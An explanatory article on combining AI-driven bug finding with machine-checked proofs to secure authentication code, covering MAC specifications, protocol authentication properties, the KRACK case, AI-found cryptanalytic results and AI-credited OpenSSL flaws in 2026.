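# Combining AI Bug Finding with Machine-Checked Proof to Secure Authentication Code

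## Authentication code, bug finding and proof: the background

Authentication code is the part of a program that checks whether a message, certificate, key or user is genuine. A phone runs it before installing an update, a browser runs it before showing a bank's page, and a web service runs it on nearly every request from a logged-in user. Such code is often short, but when it accepts something it should have refused, the encryption and access rules behind it no longer protect the system, because the system is dealing with the wrong party.

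Engineers have two broad ways of gaining confidence in authentication code. Bug finding means looking for inputs or lines of code that make the program go wrong. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the program meets a precise statement of what it must do. For decades, formal verification was specialist work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify.

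AI systems now do both bug finding and proof. In July 2026, the security firm zkSecurity reported in *AI meets Cryptography 1* that its scans of more than 200 cryptographic projects had produced over a thousand candidate findings. In October, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Whether combining the two methods gives stronger guarantees than either alone depends on what each can establish, and authentication code is a demanding test of this.

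### Three checks

The simplest case is a message tag. Sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender feeds the key and the message into a function known as a message authentication code, or MAC, and attaches the short result, the tag. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares. NIST's *Message Authentication Codes* lists the three general-purpose MACs that the US standards agency approves: HMAC, KMAC and CMAC. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, define the first of them as

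HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

Here H is a cryptographic hash function, which maps an input of any length to a short digest of fixed length. K₀ is the key K, padded or hashed to fit H's block size. The symbol ⊕ means bitwise exclusive-or, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and opad and ipad are fixed constants. With SHA-256 as H, the tag is 32 bytes long.

A valid tag assures the receiver that someone who knows the key produced it for exactly this message. It does not assure a third party of this, because the receiver could have made the tag too. Some systems shorten tags to save space, which makes them easier to guess. An attacker who may try 2ᵗ different tags of λ bits succeeds with probability 2^(t−λ). Sönmez Turan and Brandão calculate that a system with 64-bit tags and a tolerated forgery probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ must stop using a key after 2²⁴ (about 17 million) failed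 checks. The authentication code therefore has to count failures as well as compare tags.

A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, such as a website's. The browser must check the signature on the certificate and also check that the server holds the private key that matches the public key in the certificate. In many connections the server shows this by signing part of the handshake, the opening exchange of messages.

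In February 2014 Apple fixed a flaw in that last step. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) traces it to a duplicated line, "goto fail", which made the program jump to the end of the function before comparing anything. The status variable still held the success value from the previous step. The code still checked certificates correctly, but the check that tied the connection to the certificate could never fail. Most software on Apple's systems relied on that function, though Chrome and Firefox did not.

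After a user logs in, a server issues a signed token so that the user doesn't have to type a password on every request. The token, commonly a JSON Web Token (JWT), names its issuer, the user and often the service it is meant for (its "audience"). Every service that receives the token must check the signature and then the names. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) catalogs how these checks go wrong. Some libraries took the name of the signing algorithm from the token itself and, if that name was "none", accepted the token without checking a signature. Others blocked the word "none" in only one spelling. Some did not distinguish successful decryption from a valid signature, and some applications accept tokens meant for a different service. The draft, which Sheffer and colleagues revised again in August 2026, requires libraries to let developers specify the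 permitted algorithms and to use no others.

These are logic bugs, flaws in which the program runs normally but breaks one of its own rules. A memory error often causes an obvious crash, but a missing check doesn't. Legitimate connections and logins still succeed, so nothing looks wrong. Neither GCC nor Clang flagged a stripped-down version of Apple's duplicated line, even with their usual full set of warnings on.

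Opinions at the time differed slightly on whether ordinary testing would have caught the flaw. According to ImperialViolet, a test could have caught it but would have been awkward to write, because it needs a separate implementation that can send deliberately invalid handshakes. Google's Chromium project had such a tool, but the blog's author could not recall a test for this exact case. *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture* (2014) makes a more hopeful case for unit tests, which exercise one function in isolation. Either way, someone has to think of testing that the code rejects what it should, and programmers mostly test that things work.

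### What a proof is made of

A toy function makes the vocabulary concrete. Let verify(key, message, tag) return true or false, and let it return true exactly when the tag equals MAC(key, message). Written out, that is its specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do:

for all k, m, t: verify(k, m, t) = true ⇔ t = MAC(k, m)

A program has functional correctness if it returns the result its specification requires on every permitted input. The double arrow means that verify accepts every correct tag and accepts nothing else. Both parts are necessary, because a function that always returns true satisfies the first, and Apple's broken check behaved much like that. Anyone who specified only the first part could prove the broken function correct.

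A library function's API contract states the conditions on its inputs and outputs that callers rely on, including which inputs are "permitted". The contract for verify might require a tag of exactly 32 bytes, which leaves the calling code to check the length. If a developer who doesn't know this omits the check, no proof about verify will reveal the bug.

A machine-checked proof is a proof, written in a formal language, that a program meets its specification, and it is accepted only if a checking program verifies it. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq or F* that keeps the definitions, the theorem and the steps of the argument together. The checker applies the same rules whoever supplied the steps, which gives AI-written proofs an appeal that AI-written code lacks. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience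 Report)* (2026) states that the guarantee is the same whether a human or a language model wrote the code.

Other verifiers, such as Verus and Dafny, use an SMT solver for much of the proof work. An SMT solver is a program that tries to settle logical and arithmetic goals automatically. For verify, the solver would search for values of k, m and t on which the code's result and the specification disagree. If it proves that no such values exist, the goal holds. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. It may also run out of time without an answer.

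Every proof relies on axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. A proof about verify might take as an axiom that the hash routine it calls computes SHA-256 correctly. Concluding that a message is authentic because its tag matches also requires assuming that nobody without the key can produce a fresh valid tag. A false axiom can make false theorems provable.

The trusted base is everything a proof takes for granted: the specification, the axioms, the checker, the compiler and the model of the hardware. Its size depends heavily on the method. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues for proving things about the finished machine code, since that removes the compiler from the trusted base. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, did this for the messaging protocol Signal. Their AI agents generated about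 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. A reviewer who trusts Lean's checker does not need to read the proof, but someone still has to read the 26,000 lines, because the checker would not catch a mistake in them.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) reduce the problem to two questions that a proof checker cannot answer: whether the formal model matches the real program, and whether the specification expresses what people wanted. If a language model translates the source of `verify` into Lean, the theorem is about the Lean version, and the proof can succeed even if the translation dropped an error path. Tolmach and Klaus therefore prefer a mechanical translation with defined rules, so that an engineer who finds a wrong rule can correct it for every program at once.

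### One function under four methods

Suppose verify compares the tag with the correct MAC byte by byte, but only for as many bytes as the caller supplied, and the programmer forgot to check the tag's length. An empty tag then passes, because there are no bytes to compare.

A test runs the function on a chosen input and compares the answer with a known one. NIST publishes test vectors for HMAC, each a key and a message with the right tag. The faulty verify would correctly accept all of those tags and refuse a wrong tag of 32 bytes. Only a test with a short tag would expose the bug. Passing a test shows only that the program was right on that input, and Sönmez Turan and Brandão caution that a proper validation has to check many input and output pairs.

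Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to provoke a failure. A fuzzer would probably try an empty tag within seconds, but it would not detect the bug, because the function would return true without crashing. The fuzzer needs a bug oracle, which is an automatic signal, such as a crash, that a bug has been hit. An engineer can supply one by adding a condition to the code that whenever verify returns true, an independently computed MAC must equal the whole tag. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes CODE-AUGUR, a system from the National University of Singapore that automates this idea. A language model writes explicit conditions into the source code, and a fuzzer then tries to break them.

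Even with a good oracle, the choice of inputs matters. For example, a different bug might make verify compare only the first 8 of the 32 bytes. A random tag matches those 8 bytes with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so at a million runs a second a purely random fuzzer would expect to wait more than half a million years to find the bug. A fuzzer that starts from a correct tag and changes its last byte finds it at once. A run that ends with no report shows that none of the inputs tried triggered the oracle, and how strongly that suggests the code is correct depends on both the oracle and the inputs.

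An AI code reader is a language model that inspects source code for flaws. It doesn't need a crash or a lucky input to find one, because it can notice a missing length check by reading the code, as a human reviewer would. Somebody must still confirm what it reports. At zkSecurity, people validated each candidate before reporting it. The seven bugs the firm described in Cloudflare's cryptography library CIRCL were all real, but the AI's severity rating matched Cloudflare's on only two. In one case, the AI found a missing check but lowered the severity because the contract left that check to the caller, while Cloudflare rated the flaw high. If the AI reports no bugs, that is only weak evidence that the code has none.

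A proof attempt on the faulty verify gets stuck at the bug. For a short tag, the prover must show that the tag equals the MAC, knowing only that the two agree on as many bytes as the tag contains. That doesn't follow, so no proof exists. Once the programmer adds the length check, the proof can go through, and it covers every key, every message and all 2²⁵⁶ possible 32-byte tags. It also rules out the eight-byte slip without anyone having to think of it. Galois, a formal methods company, compares this with the Pythagorean theorem, which mathematicians prove for all right triangles without measuring any.

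### The asymmetry

A found bug shows that one fault exists, but not how many others remain. Anyone can confirm the bug by running the program and recognizing that the result is wrong, without an agreed specification. Even ten thousand further searches that find nothing would not prove that no faults remain, although they may reasonably increase a person's confidence. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that failing to find a working exploit for repaired code is not a mathematical proof of security.

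By contrast, as Chaudhuri and colleagues write, a proof rules out every bug or attack that would violate the stated properties, including those nobody has imagined. It establishes nothing about anything else. The theorem about verify does not cover key storage, the counter that should retire a key after too many failures, or the time the comparison takes, which can leak information about the correct tag. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* describes how the cryptocurrency project KelpDAO lost $292 million after an attacker compromised a single outside verifier, which then signed a forged message. The code behaved as written, and even a perfect proof of the signature check would not have prevented the theft.

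CSET notes that results such as Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide non-trivial properties of arbitrary programs, also limit AI. These results rule out a method that always succeeds on every program, but they don't prevent people or AI systems from proving a particular property of a particular program, especially a short one like verify. The practical obstacles have been labor and the difficulty of writing the right specification.

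### Ways of joining the two

AI bug finding and machine-checked proof are each strong roughly where the other is weak, which is the reason to combine them. People can do this in at least three ways, and each raises an empirical question.

A team can search for bugs first and then prove the repair correct. Repairs are often too narrow, and CSET warns against "patching the exploit", which blocks one route to a flaw but leaves its cause in place. In verify, a hasty patch might refuse the empty tag and still accept some tags one byte long. A proof against the full specification would fail on that patch and succeed only on a fix that removes the flaw. It needs to be shown that teams have the resources to write such a proof for each serious repair, and that the proof survives the next change to the code. Keeping it valid takes proof repair, which means changing a proof so that it passes again after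 the code, the specification or the tools have changed. zkSecurity also stresses that verification has to keep up with the real implementation and its assumptions as they change.

A team can also start with the proof and use its failure to find a bug. This approach predates language models. *An interesting SSL implementation bug* (Frama-C, 2014) describes how an analysis tool for C could not establish that a buffer passed to a function was large enough. This looked like a false alarm, but checking the one place that called the function revealed a real vulnerability. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries had turned up bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Tolmach and Klaus relate that Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code, had a model formalize one of Anthropic's own software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They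 accept the bugs as real but add that such a run does not yet show the code to be correct. A stuck proof can also mean a wrong specification, a bad translation or a prover that stopped too early, so it would be useful to know how often it means a bug.

The remaining option is to search the parts that no proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that the fuzzing found two bugs in 105 million executions, both outside the verified code. This is a single case, and it involves compression rather than authentication, but it suggests a practical use for the trusted base as a list of places where faults could remain.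 A fuzzer can test a runtime or a parser on that list. It is much less clear what kind of search would find an error in the specification itself, because the program and the proof would agree with each other and both be wrong.

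## What a theorem about authentication says

The specification of the toy function verify requires only that the code accept exactly the correct tags, and it includes no attacker. The receiver wants to know whether an accepted message came from someone who holds the key. Proving that it did requires a different theorem about a different object.

Researchers prove theorems about authentication at four levels. A theorem about an algorithm treats it as a mathematical function, such as HMAC, and puts an upper bound on an attacker's chance of producing a valid tag without the key. A theorem about a protocol, such as the handshake that opens a secure connection, covers what each party may conclude after exchanging messages. A theorem about source code covers the program a developer wrote, including its buffers, lengths and error paths. A theorem about a compiled program covers the instructions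 that the processor runs.

A proof at one level does not carry over to the next, as the missing length check in verify shows. The theorem that nobody can forge HMAC's 32-byte tags holds however the code is written. But the faulty verify does not check for a full HMAC tag and accepts an empty one, so an attacker gets in without forging anything.

### Unforgeability

Cryptographers define unforgeability as a game between an attacker and a referee. The referee picks a secret key at random. The attacker may ask for the correct tag on any message, and may submit pairs of a message and a tag to learn whether they pass. It wins if a pair passes and it never asked for a tag on that message. The rules are generous to the attacker because real attackers see many valid tags and can sometimes influence what a server will tag.

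A MAC is secure if every attacker with limited time and limited requests has only a small chance of winning. For a MAC with λ-bit tags and an attacker that submits v pairs, a standard bound is

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ v/2^λ + δ

Here δ measures how well an attacker with similar resources could tell the MAC apart from a truly random function. If the referee replaces the MAC with a random function, the right tag for a new message is a uniformly random string, independent of everything the attacker has seen. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 2^−λ, so the probability that any of v attempts succeeds is at most v/2^λ. If the attacker did much better against the real MAC, we could use its success rate to tell the MAC from the random function, and δ limits how well that can be done.

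The term v/2^λ is the same guessing probability that requires systems with short tags to count failed checks. With 32-byte tags it is negligible, since even 2⁶⁴ attempts contribute only 2⁻¹⁹². The bound therefore depends almost entirely on δ, which nobody can calculate but cryptographers assume is small.

The game for signatures is the same except that the attacker also receives the public key. It can check guesses without the referee as often as it likes, so counting failed attempts no longer helps. An attacker with unlimited time could always find a valid signature by trial and error, so every unforgeability theorem for signatures depends on some computation being too hard.

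The definition doesn't cover replay, a common kind of failure. Suppose the attacker records a genuine message, "pay Bob $100", together with its valid tag, and sends both again. The receiver's check passes, but this isn't a win in the game, because the key holder did tag that message. The protocol has to prevent replays.

### Lowe's hierarchy

"The two parties authenticated each other" can mean several things, and the computer scientist Gavin Lowe ranked four of them by strength in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (1997). Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, write them as logical formulas built from two events. Commit(I, R, n) means that the initiator I has finished a run of the protocol, apparently with the responder R, and holds the data n. Running(R, I, n) means that R has taken part in a run, apparently with I,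 and holds the data n. Each property requires that whenever Commit(I, R, n) occurs, something else is also true:

| Property | What must be true when Commit(I, R, n) occurs | Failure it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | Running(R, I′, n′) for some I′ and n′ | R never took part, and someone else answered in R's name |
| Weak agreement | Running(R, I, n′) for some n′ | R took part, but believed it was dealing with someone else |
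| Non-injective agreement | Running(R, I, n) | I and R dealt with each other but hold different data, such as different keys |
| Injective agreement | Running(R, I, n), and no other Commit with the same n | An attacker replays one run by R, and I accepts it twice |

Aliveness is a very weak guarantee. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026) explains that it doesn't ensure that R ever dealt with I, or that R has run the protocol recently. The Needham–Schroeder protocol (1978) satisfies aliveness, according to *Dynamic Tags for Security Protocols* (2014). Yet in 1995 Lowe showed that a dishonest participant could use its own session with one party to impersonate that party to another. The impersonated party was alive and running the protocol, but not with the victim, which weak agreement forbids. The replayed payment to Bob satisfies non-injective agreement, since payer and bank agree on the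 names and the amount. It fails injective agreement because the bank accepts one order twice.

The formulas do not require that R's run came before I's conclusion. Lowe's original definitions did, but Wilson and colleagues prove that for whole protocols the condition adds nothing. Suppose I finished first and R took part only afterward. An attacker who controls the network could cut the network as soon as I finished, and R would then never take part. That shorter run violates the formula without the time condition, so any protocol that satisfies this formula in all its runs also satisfies the version with the time condition.

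Requiring too strong an authentication property can raise a false alarm about a sound protocol. When a browser opens an ordinary secure web page, the server proves who it is and the user stays anonymous. The server cannot agree on the identity of a client it doesn't know, so weak agreement fails, and so do the two stronger agreement properties, although nothing is wrong. Wilson and colleagues therefore define one-way versions of those two properties, which drop the requirement that the responder knows the initiator's name. They observe that an earlier formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3, the current web encryption protocol, had in effect proved the one-way version of non-injective agreement. That theorem did not exclude replay attacks on TLS, though this doesn't mean that any exist.

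### Symbolic and computational proofs

Protocol proofs come in two traditions, which simplify different things. In a symbolic proof, messages are terms in a small algebra, and the attacker can do only what the algebra's rules allow. *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* describes the standard attacker, which Dolev and Yao introduced in 1983. All traffic passes through this attacker, who can read, alter and redirect any message but can decrypt only with the right key. Researchers call this assumption about encryption perfect cryptography.

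The simplification makes automation possible. In Tamarin, a widely used symbolic prover, an analyst writes the protocol as a set of rules and the desired property, such as one of Lowe's, as a formula. Tamarin then searches for a run that violates the formula. If it finishes, it returns either a proof that no such run exists or the run itself, which is an attack on the model. Analysts have checked Lowe's properties this way on deployed standards. *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (2018), for example, does so for the standard that phones and mobile networks use to authenticate each other.

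In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any program with a limited running time, as in the unforgeability game. The theorem bounds the attacker's probability of success, and the bound is small only if a specified problem is hard. For instance, *Proving the TLS Handshake Secure (As It Is)* includes a 3,000-line proof about one way of exchanging keys, which assumes that an attacker cannot easily turn one ciphertext into another with the same content. Such proofs idealize the cryptography less, but they still usually assume that keys are perfectly random and that the attacker learns only what the game reveals. Neither tradition covers a program that leaks its key through timing unless the analyst adds the leak to the model.

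Computational proofs have also been harder to automate. Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) report in *ShannonProver* that machine-checked proofs of two encryption schemes originally took experts a few person-weeks for MEE-CBC and a few person-months for ChaCha20-Poly1305. Their system of AI agents produced complete proofs in about two hours and five hours, respectively, starting from a human-written specification of the scheme, the security definitions, the assumptions and the main theorem. This saves a lot of labor, but it does not help if the human chose the wrong security game.

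### The property nobody stated about WPA2

WPA2 protected most Wi-Fi connections for more than a decade. It opens with a four-message handshake in which a device and an access point each show that they know a shared secret, often derived from the network password, and agree on a fresh key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal correctness proof for this handshake. Other researchers had proved that the encryption used after the handshake was secure as long as no nonce, a number meant to be used once, repeated under the same key. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody had attacked the handshake in over a decade except by guessing passwords.

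In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset the nonce counter, so nonces repeated and the condition in the encryption proofs no longer held. Attackers could then decrypt traffic and, with some of the permitted ciphers, forge it. Vanhoef had noticed the problem while rereading code.

Both older proofs were correct. The handshake did produce a secret key, and the encryption was secure as long as nonces did not repeat. But nobody had stated, let alone proved, that a device installs each key only once, so that the handshake never causes a repeated nonce. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), blames the fact that people examined the handshake and the encryption separately and apparently never in combination.

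Adding the Wi-Fi standard's security requirements to the proofs would not have exposed the flaw. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* describes Tamarin models of the vulnerable handshake that satisfy every security property the standard demands. The paper concludes that the standard's list was insufficient and proposes an additional property that the flawed handshake violates.

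In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) identify three simplifications in the 2005 analysis, each of which was enough to hide the flaw. The earlier model ignored the properties of the encryption layer. It included only one of the protocol's several counters and assumed that this counter always increased, which the standard did not ensure. It also treated the handshake as a straight sequence of steps, although the real handshake can return to an earlier state when a message is lost. Assuming perfect cryptography would also have hidden the flaw, because a repeated nonce does no damage in a purely symbolic model.

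Whether a better proof was feasible at the time is debatable. Green thought nobody had examined the combination because doing so was hard, with protocols near the limit of what people can reason about. A reader commented on the post that the proofs were not hard to put together and would have exposed the bug if the standards body had required one. Later work partly supports both views. Cremers and colleagues built a Tamarin model covering the handshake, key renewal, a power-saving mode and the encryption layer, and let the attacker learn a key as soon as one of its nonces repeated. Without the fixes, the attack appears in the model. With them, the analysis took about 70 lemmas. Tamarin needed around two hours for nearly all of them and some human guidance for three. Ruling out repeated nonces was the most complicated part of proving the session key secret.

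They proved secrecy of the keys and injective agreement from both sides. The guarantees for the two sides differ slightly because the device sends the last message and cannot know whether it arrived. The device can conclude only that the access point got as far as sending the previous message.

This proof mattered because informal reasoning about the repairs had already failed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found variants of the attack that got around both. Cremers and colleagues proved that two of Vanhoef and Piessens' countermeasures, one from 2017 and one from 2018, together suffice for the properties stated in the proof. The proof left open whether a device could still reinstall a group key, the key for broadcast traffic, on the receiving side. Reading the result as "WPA2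 is secure" without the list of properties would therefore be a mistake. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* partly blames such misreadings on verification researchers, who are tempted to announce that they have proved a protocol secure when they have proved something narrower.

### From the protocol to the running program

The repaired protocol can still be implemented insecurely. Some Wi-Fi chips continued to encrypt and send data after a device had disconnected, a flaw known as Kr00k. Cremers and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't permit this behavior, so their theorem about the standard still holds, even though owners of those chips were vulnerable.

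Some researchers have proved agreement properties directly about source code. *A Generic Methodology for the Modular Verification of Security Protocol Implementations* (2022) does so with separation logic, a method for reasoning about programs that change shared memory. Its main case is WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. The proof of injective agreement must show that the code never finishes two runs with the same nonce. If the code doesn't check for replayed messages, the proof fails, even if the protocol's design is sound.

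Galois uses the term "end-to-end" for proofs that connect a high-level security property to source code, and in 2017 described the tools for them as increasingly usable. These proofs usually stop at the source code and assume the compiler is correct. The recent proofs about Signal extend to the compiled program, but whoever writes the specification still has to choose the right security property.

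### The assumption underneath

All of these theorems have the form "if these assumptions hold, then the attacker fails". The assumptions are usually that the keys are random and secret, and that the attacker has no more access than the model gives. The most important assumption is that the underlying algorithm is hard to break, which in the bound for MACs means that δ is small.

Nobody has proved this kind of hardness for the signature schemes in use. A proof that any signature scheme resists all efficient attackers would imply that P ≠ NP. People trust a particular algorithm because experts have tried to break it and failed. A machine-checked proof about authentication therefore rests on the same kind of evidence as a long bug hunt that found nothing. Such evidence can be overturned suddenly. An attack that took an hour on a laptop completely broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST competition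 for quantum-resistant cryptography.

AI systems have begun to add to this record. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes attacks that the model Claude Mythos Preview found on the algorithms themselves. A proof about the code could in principle rule out the programming errors that the model had earlier found in cryptographic libraries, but it could not rule out a weakness in the mathematics.

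One attack is on HAWK, a signature scheme in the third round of another NIST competition. HAWK's security relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but not whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. The model found one after about 60 hours of work, which cost roughly $100,000. Experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years over two rounds of the competition. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected number of steps to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so it remains impractical against larger keys, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength.

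If a team had already verified a HAWK program down to the machine code, the proof would still have passed the checker the next morning. A theorem showing that any forger could be used to solve the lattice problem would also have remained correct. Only the estimate of how hard that problem is would have changed, and proof checkers don't check that estimate.

The other attack is on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, which is commonly used to build the MAC called CMAC. AES-128 scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's safety margin. Claude's attack works on 7 rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. But the attacker needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choosing, which is far more than is feasible.

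Neither result affects a deployed system, since HAWK is only a candidate and the attack on AES does not break the full cipher. The HAWK attack is easier to check because it comes with code that recovers keys. Nobody can run the AES attack, and Anthropic reports that two of its researchers took nearly a month to become confident in a method that the model had found in a week.

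## Flaws that AI systems have found in cryptographic and authentication code

Most of the flaws that AI systems have found in cryptography are ordinary programming errors, unlike the attacks on HAWK and AES, which targeted the mathematics. The fullest public record of these errors concerns OpenSSL, an open-source library that protects much of the world's internet traffic. With each security release, OpenSSL's maintainers publish an advisory that describes every flaw, rates its severity and names the people who reported it, so anyone can compare what AI companies announce with what the maintainers accepted.

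### OpenSSL in 2026

In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 flaws, and the security company AISLE announced that its "autonomous analyzer" had found all of them. According to AISLE, some of the flaws dated back to 1998, and the analyzer also caught six bugs before they reached a release. AISLE did not mention formal methods in its account.

The maintainers' advisory, *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]* (Mraz, 2026), supports the claim, although someone at another company had independently reported one of the 12 flaws. OpenSSL rated one flaw High, one Moderate and ten Low. The High one was in the code that reads CMS, a format for signed and encrypted messages. That code copied a field of the message into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it fit. The copy happened before the code checked the message's authentication tag, so an attacker needed no key.

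In April, AISLE claimed credit for five of seven OpenSSL flaws. OpenSSL (2026) credits AISLE on five, all rated Low, but other people had reported two of them first. AISLE's report on one of those two was the last of six and arrived more than six weeks after the first. An engineer at the software company Red Hat reported the only flaw rated Moderate. AISLE lists one of its five flaws at 9.1 out of 10 on the standard industry severity scale. OpenSSL rated it Low because the program reads at most 15 extra bytes, only on certain processors, and does not reveal them.

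AISLE also argued from the April results that a system combining several models finds more than even the most powerful single model, because Anthropic had reported only one of the seven flaws. But a count of credits doesn't show how hard each company looked, and the ranking reversed in June, when OpenSSL (2026) credited Anthropic's Alex Gaynor, alone or with others, for seven of 18 flaws and AISLE for two.

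| Release (2026) | Flaws fixed | High / Moderate / Low | Credited at least partly to AISLE, Anthropic or OpenAI | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 1 / 1 / 10 | 12 | 1 |
| April | 7 | 0 / 1 / 6 | 5 | 3 |
| June | 18 | 1 / 5 / 12 | 10 | 6 |
| August | 9 | 0 / 3 / 6 | 2 | 4 |

The AI column is only a rough guide, because OpenSSL credits people and their employers and rarely mentions tools. In June it named Claude once, for a High-rated memory error that Thai Duong of the security firm Calif.io had reported in a function that checks signatures. Gaynor's entries include no model name. Some researchers with no listed tie to an AI company may also have used AI. The two August credits went to a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits working with OpenAI (Mraz, 2026, *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*).

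On December 1, OpenSSL fixed another 16 flaws, bringing the total to 62 in five releases. One of the 16 let an attacker bypass the check on a server's name, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Of the 46 flaws through August, only three affected OpenSSL's FIPS module, which contains its government-approved algorithms. Most of the others were in the surrounding code that parses messages, certificates and key files, or in less common ciphers. Verifying only the approved algorithms would have left nearly all of these flaws in place.

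### Checks that accepted too much

Most of the 46 flaws let an attacker crash a program or exhaust its memory. Eight of the 46 could cause OpenSSL to treat data as authentic without properly checking it. AISLE or Anthropic staff reported seven of these eight, although other people had reported two of the seven first.

In three cases the tag or signature did not protect the whole message. With some algorithms, OpenSSL's command-line tool signed and verified only the first 16 megabytes of a file but still reported success. One routine for AES-OCB, a cipher that encrypts a message and computes its tag in one operation, left up to 15 bytes at the end of the message not covered by the tag. Another code path for the same cipher produced a tag that did not depend on the message, so a tag from one genuine message would also be valid for forged ones.

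Two flaws in OpenSSL involved empty messages. The tag on an empty message still matters because it can protect unencrypted data sent alongside the message. For AES-SIV and AES-GCM-SIV, OpenSSL computed the expected tag only if the message had content. In August, it fixed the function `EVP_Cipher`, which, for two other ciphers, had reported success on an empty message without checking the tag.

Two more flaws let the sender choose the parameters of the authentication check. A CMS message specifies its own cipher and tag length, and OpenSSL accepted a cipher that provides no authentication and a one-byte tag. A PKCS#12 file, which stores a user's certificate and private key, specifies the length of the MAC key that protects it. OpenSSL accepted a length of one byte, which gives a forged file a 1 in 256 chance of passing. The token libraries that let a token specify its own signing algorithm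 made a similar mistake.

The eighth flaw resembles Apple's duplicated line. When a certificate authority replaces its root key, the old key signs the new certificate, and the client must check that signature. A typo made OpenSSL put the wrong certificate into the chain, so the check covered little more than names and algorithm identifiers. An attacker needed privileged credentials to exploit this, so OpenSSL rated the flaw Low. It rated five of the others Low and only two Moderate, mainly because exploiting them required an unusual setup or a rarely used function.

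An attempt to prove the code correct against a specification like verify's would have failed on the flaws with partial protection and with empty messages, because the code accepted tags that were wrong for the whole message. It might well have succeeded on the two flaws where the sender chose the parameters of the check. A forged PKCS#12 file with a one-byte key carries the correct tag for that key, so a program can compute HMAC correctly and still accept the file. To rule this out, the specification's author must also remember to require a minimum key length.

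### What the searches left behind

In the January release, OpenSSL fixed a memory error that AISLE had reported in the PKCS#12 code. The code trusted the key length stated in the file, so a large value overflowed a buffer. The repaired versions still accepted a very small length, as in the one-byte key described above. Pavol Žáčik of Red Hat reported that flaw in March, and Gaynor reported it in April.

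The history of `EVP_Cipher` is similar. On April 16 Gaynor reported that it mishandled AES-OCB and, separately, that AES-SIV and AES-GCM-SIV mishandled empty messages. OpenSSL fixed both problems in June. In July Billy Brumley of the Rochester Institute of Technology reported that `EVP_Cipher`, when used with AES-OCB, skipped the tag check on empty messages. The June fixes had corrected the two reported problems but missed this flaw, which combined them.

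The extent of a known flaw can also be unclear. Two weeks after the January release, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that the High-rated overflow also affected a second type of CMS message, and OpenSSL corrected its advisory.

No one knows how many flaws remain, but the overlap between searchers gives a clue. If only a few were left, separate searchers would keep reporting the same ones. Through August, 14 of the 46 flaws had more than one reporter and the other 32 had only one, which suggests that many remain. The estimate is rough because the searchers were not independent. Many probably used similar tools, and nobody could report a flaw after OpenSSL had fixed it.

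AI systems from different companies can also miss different flaws. In September 2026 AISLE announced that it had found six flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had found none. AISLE stands to gain from this comparison, but it says curl's maintainers patched all six.

### Four ways of finding logic bugs

Field records can't yield a detection rate because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. Researchers can measure one in a controlled test that uses bugs they already know about. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses this kind of test to compare four ways of finding bugs with language models, and reports that the simplest worked best.

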